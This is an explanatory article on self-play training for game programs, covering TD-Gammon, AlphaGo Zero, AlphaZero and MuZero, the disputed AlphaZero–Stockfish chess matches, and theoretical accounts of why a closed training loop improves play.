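# Self-Play in Games with Fixed Rules: AlphaGo Zero, Its Successors and Their Weaknesses

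## What self-play keeps fixed and what it changes

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against itself or an earlier version of itself. The best-known examples are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without studying human games, and AlphaZero did the same for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both became stronger than any human player. The rules and the definition of a win stayed the same throughout training, but the games the programs learned from changed because the programs produced those games themselves and played better over time.

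### The games, and Go in particular

Chess, checkers, backgammon and Go are all two-player zero-sum games of perfect information. "Zero-sum" means that one player's gain is the other's loss, so if a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two results always add up to zero. "Perfect information" means that both players see the whole position, unlike in poker, where some cards are hidden. Backgammon's dice add chance, but both players see every roll.

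Some weaknesses of Go programs depend on details of the game's rules. Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections, or points, of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black starts, and stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy chain captures it and removes its stones from the board. Most rule sets forbid a move that would leave the player's own chain without liberties, unless the move captures enemy stones.

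A group of stones is alive if the opponent can never capture it. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty spaces, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both to capture the group, and can't legally fill either while the other is open. A group is dead if its owner cannot save it, even while it is still on the board. Sometimes two groups trap each other and neither has two eyes, so the players race to fill each other's liberties. In the simplest such race, whoever moves first wins if each group has four liberties, but a group with five beats a group with four no matter who starts.

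Captures could go back and forth forever, so the ko rule forbids a player to retake a single stone immediately if that would restore the previous position. The stricter superko rule forbids recreating any earlier position of the game. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Under area scoring, each side counts its own stones plus its territory, the empty points that it alone surrounds. White usually gets a few extra points, called komi, for moving second. When players differ in strength, the weaker one takes Black and may place several handicap stones on the board before play begins.

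Human players normally agree at the end of a game which stones are dead and remove them without playing out the captures. Under the Tromp–Taylor rules, a compact rule set common in computer Go, every stone left on the board counts. A player who passes before capturing a dead group can therefore lose points that a human referee would have awarded.

### Fixed rules, moving data

Self-play leaves the rules and the win condition alone while the opponent changes, and with it the training distribution: the positions and games that the program trains on, and how often each of them comes up. Write $\pi_t$ for the player at step $t$ of its training, $\mu_t$ for its opponent at that step and $G$ for the rules. A game $\tau$, meaning the full record of positions and moves, then comes from

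$$\tau \sim P(\tau \mid \pi_t, \mu_t, G), \qquad z = r(\tau),$$

where $r$ is the win condition and $z$ the result, +1 or −1. In self-play $\mu_t$ is $\pi_t$ itself or some earlier version of it. $G$ and $r$ carry no subscript: they are the same at the millionth step as at the first. The distribution $P$ moves whenever the player does. Because the learner's own play produces this shifting supply of games, one can call it a self-generated curriculum.

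Even if a learner played the same fixed opponent in every game, its data would change, because its own moves would change and lead to new positions. The data stay fixed only in supervised learning, where someone collects a set $D$ of human games and trains the program to predict the experts' moves. Each example is a pair of a position and an expert's move, $(s,a) \sim D$. $D$ has no subscript either, because the program trains on the same games however good it gets.

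Self-play improves a player with respect to a fixed goal but provides no way to detect that the goal is wrong. The importance of the goal was clear early on. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) described a program that scored positions partly by which side had more pieces. He pointed out that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would play give-away checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving pieces away. He therefore set the sign by hand and regarded it as one of the instructions that define the task.

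For the contrast between moving and standing data there is a well-matched pair of backgammon programs. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, compared his earlier program Neurogammon, which he had trained on recorded expert games, with TD-Gammon, which learned by playing itself. Both were neural networks, that is, functions with many adjustable numbers called weights. TD-Gammon's network took in a position and put out an estimate $Y$ of the result. For each roll of the dice it scored every legal move and chose the best one, for both sides. Then it adjusted its weights $w$ by

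$$\Delta w = \alpha\,(Y_{k+1}-Y_k)\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda^{k-j}\,\nabla_w Y_j ,$$

where $Y_k$ is the estimate for the $k$-th position of the game and $\alpha$ a small step size. In words: if the estimate rises or falls from one position to the next, shift the earlier estimate towards the later one. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the same correction reaches back to positions further in the past. After the last move the actual result takes the place of $Y_{k+1}$. That is the only point at which the win condition enters. Every other target is the network's own opinion, one move later.

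The weights started out random, so the first games were aimless and often ran to hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in human games. Even so, a network that saw only the raw board drew level with Neurogammon after 200,000 games. Tesauro saw an advantage in learning without teachers because human experts can be wrong. Backgammon experts had dropped many firm beliefs over the preceding twenty years.

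He also warned that in a game without dice, two copies of one program may keep visiting the same narrow set of positions and settle on a "horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go. Backgammon's dice push play into new positions, but a self-play program for Go needs another source of variety.

### Policy, value, search and ratings

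Later work calls TD-Gammon's estimate of the result a value output, meaning a number that estimates who will win from a given position. The networks in AlphaGo Zero and its successors also have a policy output, which assigns each possible move a probability according to how promising it looks. A program can play from either output alone, by choosing the most probable move or the move that leads to the best-valued position, but it plays much better if it also looks ahead.

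For decades, game programs looked ahead with minimax, which examines all moves as deep as time allows and assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, dates the break with minimax to 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search arrived. This method samples some lines of play and deliberately leaves others out. In the AlphaGo family, the search starts at the current position, the root of a tree of moves it has already examined, and follows the tree down. At each position it favours moves that have done well so far, moves with a high probability in the policy output, and moves it has seldom tried. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position, takes the network's value for it, and averages that value into every move on the path. It then starts again from the root.

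Each such pass counts as a visit to the moves on its path. When the program reaches its time or visit limit, it normally plays the move with the most visits. With the same network, more visits let the program look further ahead and usually play better, so a claim about a Go program's strength means little unless it includes the number of visits used.

Strength itself usually comes as an Elo rating. The difference between two ratings predicts the share of points that player A will score against player B:

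$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}} .$$

Players with equal ratings are expected to score evenly, while a player rated 200 points higher than its opponent is expected to score about 76%, and one rated 400 points higher about 91%. Only the differences between ratings matter, and they depend on which opponents the players have faced. A single number per player also cannot represent non-transitivity, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. A high rating also doesn't limit a player's exploitability, the game theory term for how much an opponent built specifically to beat that player could gain against it.

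### From checkers to AlphaGo

Samuel wrote his first checkers program in 1952 and completed the first one that learned in 1955, according to Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Applications and Case Studies*. It searched several moves ahead, scored the positions it reached by a weighted sum of features Samuel chose, and tuned the weights by playing against a copy of itself. Sutton (1988) called this the earliest use of temporal-difference learning, which corrects an earlier estimate using a later one and gave TD-Gammon its name. Samuel reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time, such a program could play better than the person who wrote it. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, he conceded that a much improved version still could not match the masters. TD-Gammon did reach master level in backgammon, but not through self-play from the raw board alone,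 which had produced a strong intermediate player. For the versions that played champions, Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-made features, such as the strength of a blockade, and later a search over the opponent's possible rolls and replies.

| TD-Gammon version | Hand-made features | Look-ahead | Self-play games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | no | own move only | 300,000 | level with the best other programs |
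| 1.0 | yes | own move only | 300,000 | −13 points in 51 games against top players |
| 2.0 | yes | 2 half-moves | 800,000 | −7 points in 38 games against top players |
| 2.1 | yes | 2 half-moves | 1,500,000 | −1 point in 40 games against Bill Robertie, a former world champion |
| 3.0 | yes | 3 half-moves | 1,500,000 | +6 points in 20 games against Neil Kazaros |

The figures are Sutton and Barto's. Tesauro's own article gives a different figure for the earliest version, 200,000 games. Twenty or forty games of backgammon are a small sample, given the dice, but it matters more that the opponents changed with every version. Version 2.0 also introduced the deeper look-ahead and more than doubled the training at the same time, so the match results are a poor guide to how much features, search and training each contributed.

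Go took computers the longest to master. A player has around 250 moves to choose from at each turn, against about 35 in chess, according to ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era*, and Plaat describes Go programs as stuck for years at strong amateur level. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined Monte Carlo tree search with two neural networks, one for policy and one for value. It learned first from human games and then by playing against versions of itself. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, three times European champion, by 5–0. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by 4–1, a result experts had thought was at least ten years away. The match did not show how much AlphaGo's strength depended on the human games, and AlphaGo Zero, which trained without them, was in part an answer to that question.

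### Why an equal opponent teaches well

A learner that loses every game gets the same verdict whatever it does, and so does one that wins every game. If it wins with probability $p$, the result of a game carries

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. That is one full bit at $p = 0.5$, about 0.47 at $p = 0.9$ and only 0.08 at $p = 0.99$. An opponent of exactly the learner's own strength keeps $p$ near one half, and self-play provides such an opponent at every stage, with nobody having to find or build one.

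Pollack and Blair (1998) tested this in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, using a learning method so crude that it was unlikely to explain a success by itself. They started with a network of 3,980 weights, all zero. At each step they added random noise to the current champion's weights to make a challenger, and played the two against each other a few times with the same dice for both sides. If the challenger clearly won, they moved the champion's weights 5% of the way towards the challenger's. After 100,000 generations the champion won 40% of its games against PUBEVAL, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human preferences.

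Next they varied the opponent. Instead of playing each other, the champion and challenger both played a third program, the foil. Against a weak, unchanging foil, the networks learned fast at first, then more slowly as winning became routine. Against a strong one, they learned very slowly until they began to win a fair share of games. The best results came when the current champion served as the foil. Each curve averages only four runs, but the curves fit the argument well.

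Backgammon is well suited to self-play, however. Pollack and Blair found that as long as the two sides' pieces could still hit each other, the chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so a poor move seldom decided the game. In many other games, an early blunder decides the result. Two copies of a bad player also split their games, so an even score doesn't by itself show progress. Pollack and Blair warned that equal partners can drift into what they called "mediocre stable states", for instance by playing for draws or sticking to one style, so that neither exposes the other's faults. They thought the dice prevented this in backgammon.

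They concluded that Tesauro's learning rule had helped but had not been essential, and that the success came mostly from the changing opponent and the nature of backgammon. More generally, they advised rerunning a success with the weakest method that might work before deciding what caused it. Tesauro disagreed with part of that conclusion in a reply in the same journal issue.

The same analysis applies to AlphaGo Zero, whose strength has more possible sources. The rules of Go determined the result of every game exactly and automatically, and self-play gave it an opponent that was always close to its own strength. It also used its network to search before each move, skilled engineers had designed the network and the training procedure, and DeepMind ran the system on a great deal of hardware.

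## How AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero generate their own training data

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and no games to learn from. It produced all its training games itself, in a loop that DeepMind ran for days without human intervention. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described the loop in the journal *Nature* in October 2017:

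1. Start with a network whose weights are random.
2. Before each move of a game, run a tree search guided by the network, and note what share of the visits each move received.
3. Choose the move to play by those shares.
4. Go on like this for both sides until the game ends, then score it under the rules. The result is $z$.
5. Store every position from the game, together with its visit shares and the result.
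6. Train the network on stored positions, so that its policy output moves towards the visit shares and its value output towards the results.
7. Play the new network against the best one so far. If it wins clearly, it takes over the self-play games from step 2 onwards.

In practice the steps overlapped, because DeepMind ran the playing, the training and the testing in parallel.

### How the search divides its visits

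The network received the board positions at the current move and the previous seven, plus the colour of the player to move. It needed the earlier positions because the rules forbid repeating a position, and the colour because White receives komi. Its policy output $\mathbf p$ gave a probability for each of the 361 points and for passing. Its value output $v$ was a number between −1 and +1, with +1 meaning a certain win for the player to move.

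For every move of a self-play game, the program ran 1,600 passes of Monte Carlo tree search, which took about 0.4 seconds. At each position $s$ on the way down the tree, it followed the move

$$a = \arg\max_a\left[\,Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\,\right].$$

Here $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the search has visited move $a$ from position $s$, and the sum over $b$ counts the visits to all moves from $s$. $Q(s,a)$ is the average of the values the search found after move $a$. $P(s,a)$ is the probability the policy output assigns to move $a$, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is a constant that sets the weight of this probability.

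The second term is large for moves the policy output favours, and it shrinks as those moves are visited more. A favoured move therefore gets most of the early visits, but it keeps getting them only if the positions it leads to have high estimated values.

At the end of each pass of the search, the network alone evaluated the new position. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also played the game out from such positions with a fast, crude policy (a "rollout") and used the result as a second estimate.

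### Variety, resignation and the store of games

In place of the dice that gave TD-Gammon its variety, AlphaGo Zero had two sources of chance. One was the choice of the move itself. After the search, the program played move $a$ with probability

$$\pi_a = \frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}},$$

where $\tau$ is called the temperature. For the first 30 moves of a game $\tau$ was 1, so a move with 60% of the visits had a 60% chance. After that DeepMind set $\tau$ close to zero, which meant that the program always played the most visited move.

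The other source was noise in the policy output at the root of each search:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\,\eta_a, \qquad \eta \sim \mathrm{Dir}(0.03), \quad \varepsilon = 0.25.$$

$\mathrm{Dir}$ stands for the Dirichlet distribution, which generates random probabilities that add up to one. With a parameter as small as 0.03, most of the weight lands on a few moves. A quarter of the total probability therefore went mostly to a few randomly chosen moves, so the search sometimes visited a move to which the network had given almost no probability. If the move was bad, its $Q$ stayed low and the search went back to other moves.

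To save computing time, the program resigned games that it had clearly lost. But a program that always resigns in a certain kind of position never learns that it could have won. DeepMind therefore turned resignation off in 10% of the games and set the resignation threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations would occur in games the program could have won.

AlphaGo Zero trained on positions drawn at random from its latest 500,000 games. The best network so far played 25,000 games per round, so these games covered about 20 rounds, and older, weaker games dropped out. Every 1,000 training steps, the current network played 400 test games against the best one and replaced it if it won more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass this test by luck only about one time in fifty.

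### What the network learns from one position

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term is the squared difference between the game's result $z$, from the perspective of the player to move, and the value output $v$. The second compares the visit shares $\boldsymbol\pi$ with the policy output $\mathbf p$ by multiplying each move's visit share by the logarithm of its policy probability, adding up the results and changing the sign. The last term is the sum of all squared weights multiplied by a constant, $c = 0.0001$. It keeps the weights small so that the network doesn't simply memorise its games.

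In an invented example, a position early in a game has three possible moves, A, B and C. The network's policy output gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A search of 100 visits then gives 30 to A, 60 to B and 10 to C, so the training target is 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and B replaces A as the preferred move.

The selection rule accounts for such a split. Let $c_{\text{puct}}$ be 1, and suppose the search has found average values of 0.06 behind A, 0.20 behind B and 0.16 behind C. The three scores are then

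$$0.06 + 0.6\cdot\tfrac{10}{31}, \qquad 0.20 + 0.3\cdot\tfrac{10}{61}, \qquad 0.16 + 0.1\cdot\tfrac{10}{11},$$

and each comes to about 0.25. The rule always pushes towards such a balance, because the move with the highest score gets the next visit and its score usually drops. C is worth nearly as much as B but got a sixth of the visits, because the policy output rated it low. The target therefore mixes what the search found with what the network had already learned.

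Before the update, the policy part of the loss is

$$-(0.3\ln 0.6 + 0.6\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 1.11 .$$

If the network matched the target exactly, the loss would be about 0.90, the minimum for this target. One training step moves the loss only a small part of the way there, because the same weights are used for every other position.

Suppose the network learns to match that target. The next search starts from the better probabilities, and if the values of the three moves stay the same, 100 visits now split roughly 13, 79 and 8, which gives a sharper target than before. Each round of training leaves the search with less work to do, so it can use the freed visits to look further down the better lines.

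Silver and colleagues compared the network's strength with and without search at the end of the longer of their two runs. The network alone, always playing its most probable move, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, it reached 5,185. So even after 40 days of training, the search still produced much stronger play for the network to learn from.

Because the search provides a target for every position, the program doesn't have to work out from the final result alone which moves deserved credit. The notes to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview with a robotics researcher who had rebuilt AlphaGo, identify this as the method's advantage over simpler forms of reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues wrote that the search probabilities usually select much stronger moves, but a search that relies on a mistaken value output can make a move look better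 than it is. The notes therefore overstate the case when they describe the search's move as "strictly better" every time.

### How the result ties the loop to the rules

If the network were trained only on each move's share of the search visits, nothing would correct its errors. Suppose its value output overrates the positions that follow move B. The search then visits B too often, training makes B more probable, and the next search visits B even more.

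The result $z$ corrects this. Suppose $v$ is 0.2 in the invented position. If the side to move goes on to win, the squared error is $(1-0.2)^2 = 0.64$, and if it loses, the error is $(-1-0.2)^2 = 1.44$. A single game is a very noisy signal, but over many games the average result gives the smallest error. For a side that wins 60% of its games and loses 40%, that is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If B is really a blunder, games with B should end in losses, the value estimates that favored B should fall, and later searches should choose other moves.

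However, the losses appear only if the program finds the moves that punish B when it plays the other side. If it never does, the stored results make B look sound and reinforce the program's mistake.

At the start of training, game results are the only information available. The network is random, so its value estimates are meaningless, and a search that uses them is little better than guessing unless it reaches the end of a game, where it can score the position exactly. The network therefore probably learns to evaluate positions near the end first, then earlier ones as searches from them reach positions it can already evaluate.

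AlphaGo Zero was given the rules of Go. Its search used them to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and score finished games. Throughout training, the objective was to win under Tromp–Taylor scoring, which DeepMind used because scoring by human convention is not well defined while boundaries are still open. A game ended after two passes, a resignation or 722 moves. DeepMind used Chinese rules for tournament and evaluation games.

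The program also received some help beyond the rules. The network's layout matched the grid of the board, and the training code rotated and mirrored each position to make eight examples from one. An automatic procedure tuned the search constants, and DeepMind repeated the tuning before the longer run. However, the program did not use even the standard rule of thumb that a player shouldn't fill in its own eyes.

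### The three-day and forty-day runs

In its first training run, which lasted about three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, and its network went through 700,000 training steps of 2,048 positions each. The network had 20 residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a shortcut that adds each block's input to its output. AlphaGo Zero's rating rose smoothly, without the oscillations and forgetting that earlier research had led people to expect from self-play. Within a day it was beating a network of the same design trained on human games, and after 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol.

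After AlphaGo Zero had trained for 72 hours, DeepMind had it play AlphaGo Lee under the conditions used in Seoul, with two hours per player plus extra time. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with 4 TPUs (tensor processing units, Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48 across many machines. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0.

The second run started again from random weights, with a network of 40 blocks, and lasted about 40 days. It produced 29 million games and took 3.1 million training steps. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move:

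| Program | Human games in training | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui, 2015) | yes | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | yes | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat top professionals 60–0 online, January 2017) | yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | no | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

The researchers included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the rating calculation because ratings based only on games among the programs came out unrealistically high, which they attributed to "self-play bias". Above Lee Sedol's level, though, the scale still depends entirely on games between programs, so AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is weak evidence of how it would score against an unfamiliar style of play.

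In a separate match at two hours per player, the 40-day program beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Its 327-point rating lead predicts a score of about 87%, close to the actual result. Master used the same training algorithm and network design, but it started from human games and kept AlphaGo Lee's hand-made features and rollouts. Because the programs differed in several ways, the match can't isolate the effect of the human games.

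Both runs needed a lot of hardware. Silver and colleagues report using 64 graphics processors (GPUs) and 19 servers to train the network, but not how many machines played the games. If a game lasts around 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, 4.9 million games take about 12 years of thinking time, so finishing them in three days would require roughly 1,500 searches running at once. In the 2026 interview, Jang said that work that once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars now takes a few thousand dollars of rented computing. He credited coding help from language models and pointed to KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020 that cut the computing needed by a factor of about 40.

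### AlphaZero: the same loop for three games

Go suits this kind of network unusually well because the network looks for the same small patterns everywhere on the board, and Go's rules are the same everywhere and depend on neighbouring points. Chess fits less well because pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. To test whether the loop needed Go's regularities, DeepMind removed the parts that relied on them. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reported the result in *Science* in December 2018.

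AlphaZero did not use symmetry, so it got one training example from each position, while AlphaGo Zero got eight. Its value output estimated the expected result, counting a draw as 0. DeepMind used the same network design and settings for all three games, except for the exploration noise and the learning-rate schedule. It trained a separate network from scratch for each game.

AlphaZero also dropped the test that a new network had to pass in AlphaGo Zero. It updated a single network continually and always used the latest version to generate self-play games. A training step that made the network worse therefore affected the games immediately, whereas in AlphaGo Zero it had no effect on them until a later version passed the test. Several independent AlphaZero runs still reached similar strength.

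For each game, AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps, with 4,096 positions per step. This took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go, with 5,000 TPUs playing the games and 16 newer TPUs training the network. AlphaZero overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours, but it would take a single TPU more than two years to do what 5,000 did in that time. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reports 44 million training games for chess and 24 million for shogi.

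In Go, AlphaZero, which did not use the board's symmetries, won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. Its opponent was the version trained for 700,000 steps, which was much weaker than the one from the 40-day run. In shogi, AlphaZero won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the 2017 computer world champion. In chess, it played 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

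The 1,000 games were a second attempt. In December 2017 DeepMind had announced a 100-game match against Stockfish in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. Klein noted in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* that the match took place behind closed doors, and chess programmers soon objected to the conditions.

Both programs had one minute for each move. *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, Pineta's post on a Lichess forum, reproduces a statement to Chess.com in which Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful". Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into making it identify critical moments and spend longer on them, which is useless when every move gets the same time. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) reported that most chess competitions give each player a fixed amount of time for the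 whole game. Romstad added that the version of Stockfish was a year old and ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested. According to McGourty (2018), in *AlphaZero really is that good*, other critics pointed out that Stockfish had one gigabyte of hash memory for 64 threads. A chess program uses this memory to store positions it has already evaluated.

For the second match, DeepMind gave each side three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish managed its own time. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in the computer chess championship it had won in 2016. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it had 32 gigabytes of hash memory and a database of perfect play for endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero won further matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and against a version with a strong book of opening moves.

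AlphaZero won the second match too, contrary to its critics' predictions, but by a smaller margin. The first match's 64–36 score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and the second's 574.5–425.5 to about 52. So many things changed between the matches that nobody can say how much of the difference came from Stockfish's fairer settings. Top chess programs also rarely lose, so frequent draws keep the Elo gap small even when one program is clearly better.

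Whether the hardware was fair is harder to settle. AlphaZero played on 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores, while Stockfish, which can't use TPUs, had only the cores. Silver and colleagues argued that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for. There is no standard way to convert between the two kinds of hardware, but the team also tested AlphaZero with less thinking time. It still won with a tenth of Stockfish's time but, as McGourty pointed out, lost with a thirtieth. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million, so with a tenth of the time it won while examining about one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Its network got far more out of each position, but evaluating each one also took far more computation.

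### MuZero: search without a rulebook

AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero could look ahead only because someone had programmed the rules into their search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced those rules with something the program learned. Their program, MuZero, has three connected parts:

$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1},a^k), \qquad \mathbf p^k, v^k = f_\theta(s^k).$$

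The function $h$ turns the observations $o_1,\dots,o_t$, which are the recent board positions, into a list of numbers $s^0$, called a hidden state. The function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move $a^k$ and returns the next hidden state, along with a predicted reward $r^k$ for games that award points along the way. The function $f$ predicts the policy and value from a hidden state. The search works as before, except that it moves between hidden states and uses no actual board positions beyond the current one.

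To train the model, DeepMind took a position from a stored game and had the model follow the next five moves without showing it the board again. At each step, its policy output had to match the visit shares from that point in the game, and its value output had to match the final result. For board games, leaving aside some scaling factors, the loss is AlphaZero's loss added up over the steps:

$$l = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[(z_{t+k}-v^k)^2 - \boldsymbol\pi_{t+k}^{\top}\log\mathbf p^k\Big] + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

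MuZero's loss has no term for reconstructing the board. If a capture changes who is likely to win, the hidden state has to reflect that, but the state can omit anything that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero needs no knowledge of the rules, but this is true only of its look-ahead. The environment, the software that runs the actual game, still applied the rules. After every real move it supplied the new position, with any captured stones removed. It listed the legal moves at the root of the search, so MuZero could never play an illegal one. It also ended the game and reported the result as −1, 0 or +1. Deeper in the tree, the search could try illegal moves or continue past the end of the game. This did little harm, because the network quickly learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its games, and training taught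 it to keep predicting the same value once a game was over.

MuZero used 1,000 TPUs for self-play and 16 for training. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly outperformed it in Go, where both programs used 800 visits per move but MuZero used a smaller network for each evaluation. The learned model was trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, yet in Go, searches using it performed as well as searches using the true rules, even at 10 seconds per move. This was far from guaranteed, because the model had been trained to predict only five moves at a time.

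The visit shares in stored games come from the network that played them, which may be much weaker than the current one. A variant called MuZero Reanalyze searched old positions again with the latest network and used the new visit shares for 80% of its training updates. A program can therefore improve its training targets without playing new games, but the positions and results of the old games stay the same.

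The researchers also trained MuZero on 57 Atari video games, which was not self-play because the games have no opponent. Its median score was 2,041%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of the 57 games. In Montezuma's Revenge, however, it scored 0, while the human testers averaged 4,753 points. That game gives its first points only after a long series of correct actions, and MuZero had no equally weak opponent to beat before then, as it would in self-play.

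## What theory says about playing against oneself

Every position in Go has a correct value, whether or not anyone ever works it out. This follows from a result that goes back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo in 1913. It holds for any two-player zero-sum game of perfect information that has no element of chance and must end after a limited number of moves, as AlphaGo Zero's games did after 722. To find the values, start from the finished positions, which the rules score directly, and work backwards:

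$$v^*(s) = \max_a\,\big[-v^*(s\cdot a)\big].$$

Here $v^*(s)$ is the value of position $s$ for the player to move, and $s\cdot a$ is the position after move $a$. The formula has a minus sign because the opponent moves next, and whatever is good for the opponent is bad for the player. A player who always chooses the best move by this formula plays perfectly.

A toy game shows the procedure. Two players take turns removing one or two stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. With one or two stones left, the player to move can take them all and win. With three, any move leaves the opponent one or two, so the player to move loses. With four or five, the player to move can leave three and win. This pattern continues, so the player to move loses exactly when the pile is a multiple of three.

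The same procedure would solve Go in principle, but Go has about $10^{172}$ possible states, too many to work through (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Self-play can produce an approximation to $v^*$ that a computer can evaluate in time to choose a move, but it adds no fact about Go that the rules don't already imply. In the toy game, checking whether the pile is a multiple of three replaces the whole backward calculation. A Go network has to find similar but much less exact shortcuts.

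### Whether a closed loop can create information

A common objection is that a program training only on its own games can't learn anything new, because nothing new comes in. Two theorems seem to support it. The data processing inequality states that if $Y$ comes from processing $X$ alone, then

$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W),$$

where $I(X;W)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. The other theorem concerns Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. Applying a function $f$ to $x$ can raise it by no more than the length of a program for $f$, plus a constant. AlphaZero's rules and training procedure fit in a short program. By this measure, its trained network contains little more information than that program, even though it has tens of millions of weights.

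Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, accept both theorems but argue that the theorems measure the wrong thing because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could derive perfect chess from the few hundred bytes of rules and would gain nothing by watching AlphaZero train. For an observer with limited computing power, a description of AlphaZero's algorithm is very different from the result of running it for thousands of TPU hours.

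To measure what such an observer can learn from data $X$, they consider all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$ and assign probabilities to the data. They pick the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big].$$

The first term is the program's length in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. The length $|P^*|$ is the data's "epiplexity", which measures the structure the observer can extract, and the second term measures what still looks random.

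Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, each 0 or 1, and updated them 48 times by a fixed rule that looks only at a cell and its two neighbours. They then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With one rule the models soon predicted perfectly, and with another they made no progress. With a third they kept improving as they got more computation, and it produced the most epiplexity. All three rules are deterministic and equally short. Applying a simple rule repeatedly can therefore create something to learn, but not every rule does so.

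This is a good answer to the strongest form of the objection. It is less useful as an account of AlphaZero, because the researchers did not measure the epiplexity of self-play games (their chess experiments used games from Lichess). Epiplexity measures how much structure a learner picks up, whether or not that structure helps with a particular task. It would therefore include an elaborate but mistaken way of judging Go positions, which a program could learn.

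### Self-play as policy iteration

The usual explanation of why the loop improves play is that it approximates policy iteration, a standard method for solving decision problems step by step. Policy iteration alternates between two operations. The first, evaluation, works out the value $v_{\pi_k}(s)$ of every position when both sides follow the current policy $\pi_k$. The second, improvement, changes the policy to choose the move that looks best according to those values:

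$$\pi_{k+1}(s) = \arg\max_a\,\big[-v_{\pi_k}(s\cdot a)\big].$$

In AlphaGo Zero, training the value output on game results does roughly the first job, and the search does the second.

In the toy game, the first policy always takes one stone. The table shows whether the player to move wins (W) or loses (L) when each policy plays itself. If two moves look equally good, the policy takes one stone.

| Stones in the pile | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
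|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | W | L | W | L | W | L |
| After one improvement | W | W | L | L | W | W |
| After two | W | W | L | W | L | L |
| After three | W | W | L | W | W | L |
| Perfect play | W | W | L | W | W | L |

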